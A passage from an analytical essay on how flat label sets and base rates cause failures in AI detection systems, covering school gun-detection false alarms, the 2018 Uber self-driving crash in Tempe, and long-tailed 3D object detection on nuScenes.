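Omnilert became more apologetic after the lawsuit. In October 2025 the company said that the system had "operated as designed", and the district's superintendent agreed, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. After the lawsuit, it told WMAR-2 News that the events "should not have happened" and that it was truly sorry (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). It still defended the alert, saying that the system sends anything that could be a firearm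 to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. It also said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

### A clarinet in Florida and a hidden pistol in Nashville

At Kenwood, the district's reviewers corrected the mistake, but others acted on the alert anyway. In December 2025, a Florida school locked down after ZeroEyes flagged a clarinet and the company's human reviewers approved the alert. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* also lists a clarinet among the harmless items such systems have mistaken for guns. It is therefore too strong to claim, as Sulzer did to Krietzberg, that customers "will never receive a false positive" because a person checks every detection.

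Omnilert's gun-detection software raised no alert during a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025. A 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another before he killed himself. The company told Undark that the gunman had not brandished his weapon in view of any camera running the software. A district spokesman also blamed the positions of the cameras, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*.

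If that is correct, neither a longer list of labels nor better training images could have helped. Omnilert now recommends running its software on all eligible cameras. Even if the gun had been visible, there might have been little time to respond. In Green's example of a successful detection, people took 11 seconds to verify the first alert and 9 to verify the second, each more than half the duration of the Antioch shooting.

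A student injured at Antioch sued Omnilert in May 2026. Matthews reports that the student alleges the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. These allegations are also untested.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

False alarms are hard to avoid when software searches many pictures for something very rare. Suppose a district has 7,000 cameras, about the number Baltimore County reports, and the software checks one frame per second from each for ten hours a day. The frame rate and hours are illustrative, as is the error rate below.

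$$7{,}000\times10\times3{,}600=252\text{ million frames a day}$$

If the software raises one false alarm per 100 million frames, it will raise about 2.5 a day, or about 450 in a school year of 180 days. Suppose one real gun appears in front of a camera that year, and the software detects it. The chance that any given alert is real is then:

$$P(\text{gun}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{1}{1+450}\approx0.2\%$$

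This imaginary detector is right on 99.999999% of frames without a gun, yet more than 99% of its alerts are wrong. A detector that was right on 99% of such frames, a good score on many image tests, would raise 2.5 million false alarms a day. To raise only one false alarm for each real gun, a detector could be wrong on at most one in about 45 billion frames without a gun.

In practice, errors are correlated across frames. A suspicious packet that stays in view for ten seconds appears in ten frames, and Omnilert's tracker should count it as one object. False alarms per camera per day would be a better measure, but guns would still be just as rare. The number of cameras is also uncertain. The Inspector General counted 9,500, which would raise the annual total in the example to about 620.

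Baltimore County's actual figures show a similar imbalance. The Inspector General found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. The district received thousands of alerts between November 2023 and November 2025, and fewer than 1% of them required notifying the police. Out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day, which would be about one for every 21 million frames at the example's frame rate.

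The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts were false, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents this as the Inspector General's own finding. Matthews points out that the finding was narrower. Some alerts were for replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look but did not require a call to the police. Still, the figures do not fit the "near-zero false positives" promised in Omnilert's *Seamless Integration of Leading AI Gun Detection and Full-Scale Emergency Management*, at least if "false positive" includes every alert the school receives about a harmless object.

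The rarity of guns also affects how to read the alleged 90% confidence rating. Suppose a model was trained on equal numbers of guns and harmless objects, and its 90% rating was accurate for that mixture, meaning odds of nine to one in favour of a gun. If only one in 1,000 of the objects it classifies in a school is a gun, the odds fall to about nine to 1,000, or a probability of about 0.9%. A principal who reads "90%" as a nine-in-ten chance of a gun could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Omnilert has not published how it calculates its rating, so nobody outside the company can make this correction for the Kenwood alert.

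### What human reviewers can fix

Human review makes a rare-object detector usable. ZeroEyes analyses more than three billion images a day, according to Intel's *Automated Optical AI Firearm Detection*. At the example's error rate, that would mean about 30 false alarms a day across all its customers, which a small team could easily check. It also makes sense to set a low threshold for the software when people review its alerts, because they can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds.

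A low threshold is too risky for sending armed police, because a false alarm at that stage can get someone killed. Omnilert's argument that missing a gun is the worst outcome justifies showing a doubtful image to a reviewer, but not to 15 people, any of whom might act on it. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Baltimore Banner that "Principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. He also described contacting parents whose children had been playing with toy weapons, so he apparently doesn't count toys as false positives.

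The list of labels lacks a category for toy guns, as ImageNet's did. Sulzer said that ZeroEyes' reviewers see guns daily, many of them toys or the rifles that students use in military training programmes. Some customers want the company to ignore toys, while others want to hear about them. Reviewers therefore separate toys from real guns, which the software's output does not do, but they cannot always tell the difference from a picture. In Green's example, the first detection came shortly after 5:05 p.m. and police arrived at 5:13. Omnilert's monitoring staff, who were in contact with the dispatcher, told the officers that the weapon was probably a BB gun, which the company says calmed the situation.

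The companies also report successes. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, and Sulzer spoke of dozens of arrests. The first figure combines real guns, which a school most wants to find, with fake ones, which it may want to ignore. Without the number of guns the software missed, neither figure can establish how well it works. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well scientifically but that their success in the real world is still unknown.

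A two-year official study may supply some of the missing evidence. Its first phase, described in the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), documents which weapon detection systems the state's middle and high schools use. However, the published reports will omit details about individual schools and school systems, so outsiders will not be able to use them to compare Baltimore County's results with Charles County's.

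### What caused the armed response?

Four explanations are plausible for Kenwood: a missing label, a poor image, the rarity of guns and the district's procedures.

The lack of a label for the packet is the weakest explanation for the alert. The best available label was "not a gun", and if the software had picked it, no alert would have been sent. By the test used for ImageNet's toy guns, both this and the clarinet case were ordinary classification errors, not label-set mismatches. Such errors are more likely, though, because "not a gun" covers an unlimited range of objects.

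Omnilert's spokesman attributed the alert to the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it, and said that the object in the image still looks like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has declined to release it, citing privacy. The strongest evidence against the company's explanation is that the district's reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes. They also had video, which may have settled the question where the still image could not, but Omnilert says its monitoring team sent that video along with the image, so the team could probably have reached the same conclusion.

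Because guns are rare, a district with thousands of cameras will receive false alarms regularly. But the most direct cause of the armed response was a failure of procedure, in which police acted on an alert that the district had already cancelled. If the alert had gone only to the people authorised to judge it, or if the cancellation had blocked access to the original image, the software's error would probably have ended at 7:06 p.m.

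The Florida lockdown would have been harder to prevent with better procedures, because the people who were supposed to catch the error approved it. A second reviewer might have caught it, as the district's staff did at Kenwood, but each extra check takes time that a school would not have in a real shooting.

Baltimore County changed its procedures but kept the software. It retrained administrators and police in November 2025 and said it would adopt the Inspector General's recommendations. A year later, after the students sued, the district told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

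## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the software's logs. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows to a tenth of a second how the software labelled the woman and what the car did next.

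The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the software tracked her until the collision but never labelled her a pedestrian. Many people at first assumed that the sensors had missed her. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), written about two months after the crash, called it "shocking and still unknown" why Uber's systems had failed to detect her, and tested several image detectors on the dashboard video.

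Every label in the published log came from radar or lidar. The software could also use cameras to classify objects, but the pedestrian became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. The crash is therefore evidence about a flat label set and the rules attached to it, not about ImageNet-trained weights.

### Four labels and their rules

Uber's software could label an object "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicyclist" or "other", which meant unknown. The label determined the object's "goal", meaning what such an object would typically do next. The software then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the final report, describes these rules:

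| Label | Goal | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a traffic lane | Follow the lane | Along the lane, taking earlier positions into account |
| Bicyclist in a traffic lane | Follow the lane | Along the lane, taking earlier positions into account |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | None | Possibly a continuation of the observed movement, if the label stayed the same |
| Other | None | Stays where it is, and matters only if directly in the car's path |

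The rules work for most traffic, since vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lanes. But no label's rules allowed for someone crossing in the middle of a block. Uber had reason to expect such crossings, because its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also used motorised dummies to train its operators for these encounters.

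When a label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions and predicted its path as if it had just appeared. One position gives no direction of travel, so the software could predict the path only from the object's goal, and it assumed that an object without a goal would stand still. ImageNet treats its categories as mutually exclusive, and Uber's software went further by treating an object as new whenever its category changed.

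### The last 5.6 seconds

The table follows the NTSB's timeline. Each label and prediction lasted until the next row.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Car continues |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | No history; car continues |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | History discarded; car continues |
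| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Car continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | History discarded at every change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | History discarded; car continues |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Car continues |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | History discarded; car plans to pass on the right |
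| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software expects a collision and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new label | No new prediction | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alarm because it was approaching an intersection where its planned route turned right, not because of the woman.

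The plan made 1.5 seconds before impact shows the harm in treating "other" as static. The woman was walking from the car's left to its right, but the system planned to pass her on the right, which makes sense for an object that stays at the left edge of the lane. This would have steered the car towards the side she was walking to, and within 0.3 seconds the plan no longer worked.

### Why 1.2 seconds was too late

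Uber limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²). At 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, the shortest stop under that limit is:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{20.1^2}{2\times7}\approx29\text{ metres}$$

A car at 45 mph covers 29 metres in 1.4 seconds, so 1.2 seconds was already too little. At that point the car had slowed to 43 mph but, judging by its logged speeds, was only about 22 metres from the point of impact.

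Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² limit, and the car would travel about 26 metres in that time. Stopping completely would take about 42 metres, a distance the car would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking.

When avoiding a collision required more than either limit allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber intended this pause to give the software time to check for a false alarm or the operator time to take over. If the collision was still unavoidable within the limits after that second, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to lessen the impact. False alarms can cause problems, as in the earlier braking example, but this rule did not account for the benefit of hitting a person at a lower speed.

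The car itself could brake harder. Police tests found that it could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres if the brakes reached full force instantly. Braking force takes a moment to build up, but a car does not have to stop completely to avoid a person who is walking out of its way.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one command over another if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, with its system starting to brake 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results may be too favourable. In a track test by Thatcham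 Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### Was the list of labels at fault?

The earlier test for label-set mismatch is whether the system would have worked if it had always picked the best available label. Uber's list included "pedestrian". If the software had used that label throughout, it could have predicted from her movement that she would cross the car's path, although the NTSB says only that it "might" have. The list was therefore probably adequate, and the first fault was a classification error.

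One passage in the NTSB's report says that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, which suggests that location affected the label itself. But the report's analysis says that the software could identify pedestrians and would not predict that they would jaywalk. This second account fits the published rules better, since they include one for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

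"Bicycle" was also a reasonable label for part of what the sensors detected. The woman was pushing a bicycle, and a flat list could record only the pedestrian or the bicycle. The label became dangerous because the system expected a bicycle to travel along the lane, and somebody pushing one can walk straight across it.

Given the limits on braking, the software could last have stopped the car about 2.1 seconds before impact. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it labelled the pedestrian as a bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the left lane. A person walking at an ordinary pace moves more than a metre in that time, and the software could use her positions during that second because the label had not changed. The lane-following goal apparently outweighed them.

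Keeping her history might therefore not have been enough without also changing the goals. But about three more seconds of sideways movement would have been much harder to mistake for riding along a lane. The published log is not enough to determine how much each rule contributed.

A label hierarchy probably would not have helped much. The broader label "vulnerable road user" would have covered both "pedestrian" and "bicyclist", but for the first three seconds the software used only "vehicle" and "other". The only category that covers all four labels is "object". Tracking the victim's movement regardless of the label would have been more useful for predicting her path.

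### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her last glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

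Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars, and Uber had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also faulted the company for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

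*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety, starts its account of the crash with the repeated misclassifications, followed by the disabled emergency braking and the inattentive operator. The NTSB's account differs mainly in emphasis. The investigators expected a test system to misclassify objects, and criticised Uber for having too few safeguards for when it did. That is a fair way to judge a test programme, but the same labelling errors and rules would be much harder to excuse in a car without an operator.

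According to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court.

### Uber's repairs and simulation

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, again with two people in each car. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

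Uber also removed the software's one-second delay in responding to an emergency and let it brake hard even if this would only reduce the speed of impact. Braking could build up four times as fast. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two systems.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. According to Uber, the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

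The simulation does not show how much the repair to tracking history helped by itself, because the NTSB says the new software contained "other changes" besides those made in response to the crash. The new software also gave the right label early, so the result does not show how the car would have behaved if the label had kept changing. A better test would have added one repair at a time to the old software, but neither NTSB report describes such a test. Uber also tested the new version on only one crash, which its engineers already knew well.

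Even with the old labels, the braking changes would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to a little over 20 mph if the car had braked from the moment the old software predicted a collision. This estimate keeps the 7 m/s² limit but assumes that the faster build-up would have let the brakes reach it in 0.35 seconds. Better labels or path prediction could have started the braking earlier, while there was still room to stop.

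### Changing labels in later software

Other trackers have rules similar to Uber's. Li, Danelljan and colleagues point out in *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (2022) that trackers commonly link detections from successive images only if they have the same label. They object that a car can still avoid a van it has mistaken for a bus, as long as it keeps tracking the van. In their example, a tracker that follows an object perfectly but labels it slightly wrong scores 0 on a standard measure, while one that labels the object correctly but fails to track it scores 33. Such scoring favours correct labels over accurate tracking, although avoiding a collision depends more directly on knowing how the object is moving.

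Their own tracker compares objects mainly by appearance and does not require matching labels. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) also links objects regardless of label, then gives each track its most frequent label. At Tempe, such a method could have preserved the woman's tracking history. But the software never labelled her "pedestrian", so the vote would have returned one of the labels with an unsuitable rule.

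Changing labels are a regular problem in real traffic. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that the most likely label changed during observation for 2.1% of the objects in a large dataset from Lyft's self-driving cars. Most of these changes were to or from "unknown". Replacing each label with the most common one in a half-second window corrected only 1 to 3% of the cases, because the wrong labels usually lasted too long.

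Ivanovic and colleagues therefore gave their path predictor the probability of every label instead of only the most likely label. They tested it on data from Tokyo, where the classifier was often uncertain. The table shows the average distance between an object's predicted and true positions three seconds ahead.

| Path predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Earlier method with separate components for each class | 1.52 m |
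| New method, top label only | 1.41 m |
| New method, all probabilities | 1.35 m |

Most of the improvement came before the team added the extra probabilities. Much of it may come from using the same network for all classes, which makes the prediction depend less on the label. The extra probabilities help only when the classifier spreads probability across more than one label. They made almost no difference on Lyft's data, because the classifier nearly always gave one label a probability close to 1, even when that label later changed.

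Some open-source driving software now lets a tracked object's label change. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware multi object tracker* runs its pedestrian and bicycle models at the same time, so a track can switch from one label to the other. This suits a person who gets off a bicycle and walks, though at Tempe the software also switched between "vehicle" and "other". Stable labels do not solve every tracking problem. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes how a driverless Cruise car in 2023 lost track of a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

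Some driving software also still uses an object's label to predict its goal. The Autoware Foundation's *map based prediction* gives pedestrians and bicycles an extra predicted path over a crosswalk if they move towards it or stop nearby. WATonomous' *Prediction Module*, part of a driving system that its developers updated in August 2026, retrieves an object's type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist), then uses a map to look up the lanes it could reach. Such rules can improve predictions for ordinary traffic, but WATonomous' module still has to treat a person pushing a bicycle as one of its three types.

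## Rare road users in the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets

Uber's software had four labels. Annotators of the driving dataset nuScenes had 23, including "child", "police officer" and "stroller", but the standard nuScenes test for detectors uses only ten. Researchers have since scored detectors on a longer list and found weaknesses that the ten-class test misses. Their experiments test the flat label set and the scoring that driving research shares with ImageNet, but are weaker evidence about ImageNet-trained weights because the detectors differ in much more than pretraining.

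### From 23 categories to ten

*nuScenes* (2019) introduced a dataset of 1,000 scenes, each about 20 seconds long. The standard test ignores nine of the dataset's categories: animals, debris, bicycle racks, ambulances, police cars, strollers, wheelchairs, small personal vehicles such as scooters, and things that people push or pull, such as shopping trolleys. It also merges some of the others, so rigid and bendy buses become "bus", and adults, children, construction workers and police officers become "pedestrian".

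Ignoring a category can do more harm than merging it into another. The detector must still find children when they are merged into "pedestrian". But strollers have no label among the ten classes, so a detector trained on those classes will learn to treat them as background unless engineers exclude those parts of the scene from training.

Merging has a subtler effect on the score because the merged categories differ so much in size. The counts below come from *data card nuScenes*, and the shares are calculated from them.

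| Original category | Annotated boxes | Share of "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 94.6% |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 4.2% |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.9% |
| Police officer | 727 | 0.3% |

A detector could miss every child and still find 99% of the pedestrians. The 2,066 boxes around children also represent far fewer individual children, because annotators drew a new box around the same child in each successive frame.

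### Scores on the longer list

In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), Peri, Dave and colleagues retrained existing detectors on 18 nuScenes classes. "Long-tailed" means that a few classes contain most of the objects and many classes contain very few. They divided the 18 classes into five common ones with more than 50,000 annotated objects each, seven medium ones, and six rare ones with fewer than 5,000 each: child, police officer, stroller, emergency vehicle, debris and personal mobility (such as scooters). None of the 18 is a separate class for wheelchairs, although nuScenes has 503 bounding boxes for them.

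Average precision here depends more on a detection's position than on its size. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its centre is within a set distance of the true centre. The score is averaged over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Each group's score is the mean over its classes, so a class with few objects counts as much as one with many in the same group.

CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, scored 87.7 for pedestrians when trained on the standard ten classes. When Peri's team extended the same design to 18 classes, it scored 81.2 for adults, 14.2 for construction workers, 1.3 for police officers and 0.1 for children. The low score for children does not mean that it failed to detect them, because the 18-class test counts a child labelled "adult" as both a missed child and a false adult. The ten-class test conceals such errors because it merges adults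 and children into a single pedestrian class.

Newer detectors have the same weakness. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023, later updated) compares more than a dozen of them, including CCF, a 2026 detector that uses cameras and lidar. The CenterPoint in this table is a version that Peri's team had already improved.

| Detector | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare | All 18 |
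|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseBEV (2026) | Cameras | 54.9 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 29.7 |
| CenterPoint, improved | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
| CCF (2026) | Both | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 | 47.1 |
| Best method of Ma and colleagues | Both | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 | 57.0 |

CCF and the best method differ by 0.9 points on the common classes and by 20 points on the rare ones, so comparing them only on the common classes would show almost no difference.

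### A rule that deleted rare objects

Part of the original CenterPoint's difficulty with rare classes came from how it handles overlapping boxes. It groups classes of similar shape, such as pedestrians and traffic cones, and when boxes in one group overlap, it keeps only the one with the highest score. Detectors tend to give rare classes lower scores, so CenterPoint could discard a correct "child" box because an overlapping "adult" box scored higher.

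Peri's team put all the classes into one group with a larger shared output stage and let a box delete only overlapping boxes with the same label. These changes raised the average score over all 18 classes from 31.2 to 39.2. The score for emergency vehicles rose from 0.1 to 10.3 and the score for strollers from 0.1 to 4.3, but the score for children stayed at 0.1.

### Training on three levels at once

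nuScenes arranges its categories in a tree, which the standard test does not use. Peri's team trained detectors on three levels of it, so that a child is an example of "child", "pedestrian" and "object" at the same time. This gives the detector 22 outputs: the 18 original classes, the three broader ones ("vehicle", "pedestrian" and "movable") and "object".

Softmax would make these labels compete, so the team gave each one its own yes-or-no score and added up the losses:

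$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ell(p_i,y_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of label $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the label applies and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ is a loss that puts more weight on examples that are hard for the detector. For a child, three of the $y_i$ are 1 and the other 19 are 0. This was meant to help the detector recognize rare classes using features it had learned from common ones, since every adult is also a training example for "pedestrian".

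The gain was small. CenterPoint's average score rose from 39.2 to 40.4, and its rare-class score rose from 3.5 to 4.3. Its score for strollers doubled from 4.3 to 8.7, but its score for children again stayed at 0.1. An older lidar detector, PointPillars, also gained 1.2 points overall, though its rare-class score fell from 3.4 to 2.9. The overall gains are probably real, because repeated training runs varied by less than 1% of the score.

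Other ways of using the tree did no better. A hierarchical softmax like WordTree's failed to train properly. Multiplying the scores after training, for instance "object" by "pedestrian" by "child", raised the rare-class score to at most 5.6, and the version that reached 5.6 lost 2.6 points on common classes.

All these versions report only the 18 specific labels. At test time the team's detector discards its "pedestrian" and "object" detections, because otherwise it would report the same child three times. The tree helps with training but does not produce the coarser labels that hierarchical classifiers give on ImageNet. A car could keep the "pedestrian" output and use it whenever no specific label scored highly, but the team did not test this.

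### Better cameras and more pictures

Lidar measures position well, but a stroller may return so few laser points that even a person could not recognise it. Ma and colleagues therefore combined CenterPoint's 3D boxes with labels from a separate image detector. Their method works in four steps:

1. It projects each lidar box onto the camera image and looks for an image detection that overlaps it.
2. If the two labels differ, it keeps the lidar's box and takes the label and confidence from the image detector.
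3. If the labels agree, it combines the two confidences.
4. If a lidar box has no match, it multiplies its confidence by 0.4. It drops image detections that have no match.

When the labels agree, the method combines the two probabilities of class $c$ like this:

$$p(c\mid\text{camera, lidar})\propto\frac{p(c\mid\text{camera})\;p(c\mid\text{lidar})}{p(c)}$$

Suppose 10% of objects are strollers, and the camera gives an object a 60% probability of being one while lidar gives it 30%. Applying the formula to "stroller" and "not a stroller", then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives a probability of about 85% for "stroller". The lidar's 30% raises the estimate because it is three times the 10% base rate. The formula assumes that the two detectors make independent errors within each class, which may not be true. Ma's team also chose the value of $p(c)$ that gave the best average precision.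 Their scores are good for ranking detections, but a car could not directly apply to them a rule such as "brake if the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 100".

The team added the improvements one at a time:

| Step | Rare | All 18 | Gain, all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, improved | 3.5 | 39.2 | |
| Train on three levels of the tree | 4.3 | 40.4 | +1.2 |
| Add labels from Co-DINO, a strong image detector | 16.9 | 48.1 | +7.7 |
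| Train the image detector on extra data | 23.5 | 52.6 | +4.5 |
| Put the two detectors' scores on a common scale | 27.1 | 54.9 | +2.3 |
| Combine the scores with the formula | 29.2 | 57.0 | +2.1 |

The tree contributed least, though the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the components were added. The image detector and its extra data account for more than two-thirds of the improvement. The extra data came mainly from nuImages, a collection of driving photographs labeled with 2D boxes, which take much less work to draw than 3D ones. The complete method scored 32.1 on children.

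When the team cropped the image around each lidar box and ran a good image classifier on the crop, the overall score fell to 34.0, below the score for lidar alone. They suspect that cropping removed useful context, as it did for the ImageNet classifiers.

Other teams also improved rare-class scores by using models trained on much larger collections of images. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the self-driving company Waabi that uses OWL, an open-vocabulary detector trained on more than ten billion web image-text pairs. Waabi's detector scored 27.6 on the rare classes. When the team replaced OWL with a detector trained on nuImages, the rare-class score dropped to 12.2, while the common-class score barely changed. The replacement also had a different design, so the training data may not explain the whole drop.

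Yang and colleagues warn that OWL, which is trained on web data, can confuse trucks with trailers, because people on the web describe them in similar words but driving datasets put them in separate classes. Their detector is also too slow to run in a moving car, so they suggest using it to label training data.

Camera-only detectors do worse than those with lidar, though the gap is closing. In *SemLT3D*, Vo, Vo and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-only detector to match the way OpenAI's CLIP relates pictures to class names. This raised the rare-class score from 3.2 to 6.0 but lowered the common-class score from 53.3 to 50.9. With a larger backbone, the same method reached 20.8 on rare classes, more than twice what CCF scored with lidar.

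### The oracle test

To find out how much a better image detector could help, Ma and colleagues replaced Co-DINO's output with the annotators' 2D boxes and labels but kept CenterPoint's 3D boxes. Researchers call this an oracle test because one part of the system receives the right answers.

| Source of 2D boxes and labels | Common | Medium | Rare | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 | 57.0 |
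| Annotators | 85.9 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 77.1 |

This nearly carries out the thought experiment for label-set mismatch. With correct labels on its boxes, the lidar detector would do nearly as well on rare classes as on medium-frequency ones. The 18-class list already had the right names, and the detector had put boxes around most of the rare objects. It lacked the ability to recognise them, which better training data can improve.

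However, the test does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the annotators' boxes also show where every visible object is. The system can use those locations to lower the confidence of lidar boxes that match no object, so some of the 44-point gain on rare classes must come from fewer false detections. The remaining gap to 100 is largely due to objects that lidar missed or misplaced, because the method can relabel lidar boxes but does not add new ones.

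### Partial credit for near misses

Both teams argue that detecting a child but labelling it an adult is better than missing the child. Peri's team proposed a score, hierarchical AP, that takes this into account by using distance in the tree, as Bertinetto's team did for ImageNet. "Child" and "adult" are at distance 1 because both belong to "pedestrian", while "child" and "traffic cone" are at distance 2 because they meet only at "object".

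To score the class "child", the evaluator looks at every box that the detector labelled "child". A box on a real child is correct. A box on something else normally counts as a false detection, but the evaluator can choose to ignore mistakes up to a given distance:

| What the "child" box is on | Distance 0 (ordinary AP) | Up to distance 1 | Up to distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child | Correct | Correct | Correct |
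| An adult | False | Ignored | Ignored |
| A traffic cone | False | False | Ignored |
| Empty road | False | False | False |

Suppose a scene contains ten children, and a detector draws eight "child" boxes: four on children, three on adults and one on a traffic cone. Its recall, the share of children it labels correctly, is 4/10. Its precision, the share of counted "child" boxes that are right, depends on the distance:

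$$\frac{4}{8}=0.5,\qquad\frac{4}{5}=0.8,\qquad\frac{4}{4}=1$$

If precision were the same at every confidence threshold, average precision would equal precision times recall. The detector would score 20 at distance 0, 32 at distance 1 and 40 at distance 2.

The recall for "child" is 4/10 in all three cases, whether the detector labelled the other six children "adult" or missed them entirely. The teams justify hierarchical AP with the case of a child labelled "adult", but the AP for "child" does not measure that mistake. It gives partial credit only when the detector labels an adult "child". A child labelled "adult" earns partial credit in the AP for "adult", where there are so many correct detections that it hardly changes the score.

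In the published results, CenterPoint scores 0.1 for children at all three distances, with or without training on the tree. It would score this way if it labelled nearly every child "adult", but also if it never detected children at all. The best method's score for children rises from 32.1 to 44.7 at distance 1 and 44.9 at distance 2. The rise shows that many of its "child" labels were on other people. Most of the remaining shortfall at distance 2 must come from children given another label or none, or from "child" boxes on the background.

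Ma's team also reported CenterPoint's average recall for the whole pedestrian group, which was 95.5%. If that figure counts every person equally, CenterPoint could again have missed every child, since children make up about 1% of the group. In both teams' confusion tables, detectors appear to mix up rare classes most often with the most common class in the same group, such as "adult". But the tables leave out detections that match no object, and they count a detection as a match if its centre is within 2 metres of the object's centre. A child holding a parent's hand is well within 2 metres of an adult, so some apparent confusions may be correct detections of two people side by side.

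The oracle test is the best evidence that detectors locate rare objects but mislabel them, although the team reported it only for all six rare classes together. A simpler statistic, the share of annotated children who have a well-placed box with any of the pedestrian labels, would show whether this is true for children.

### Argoverse 2

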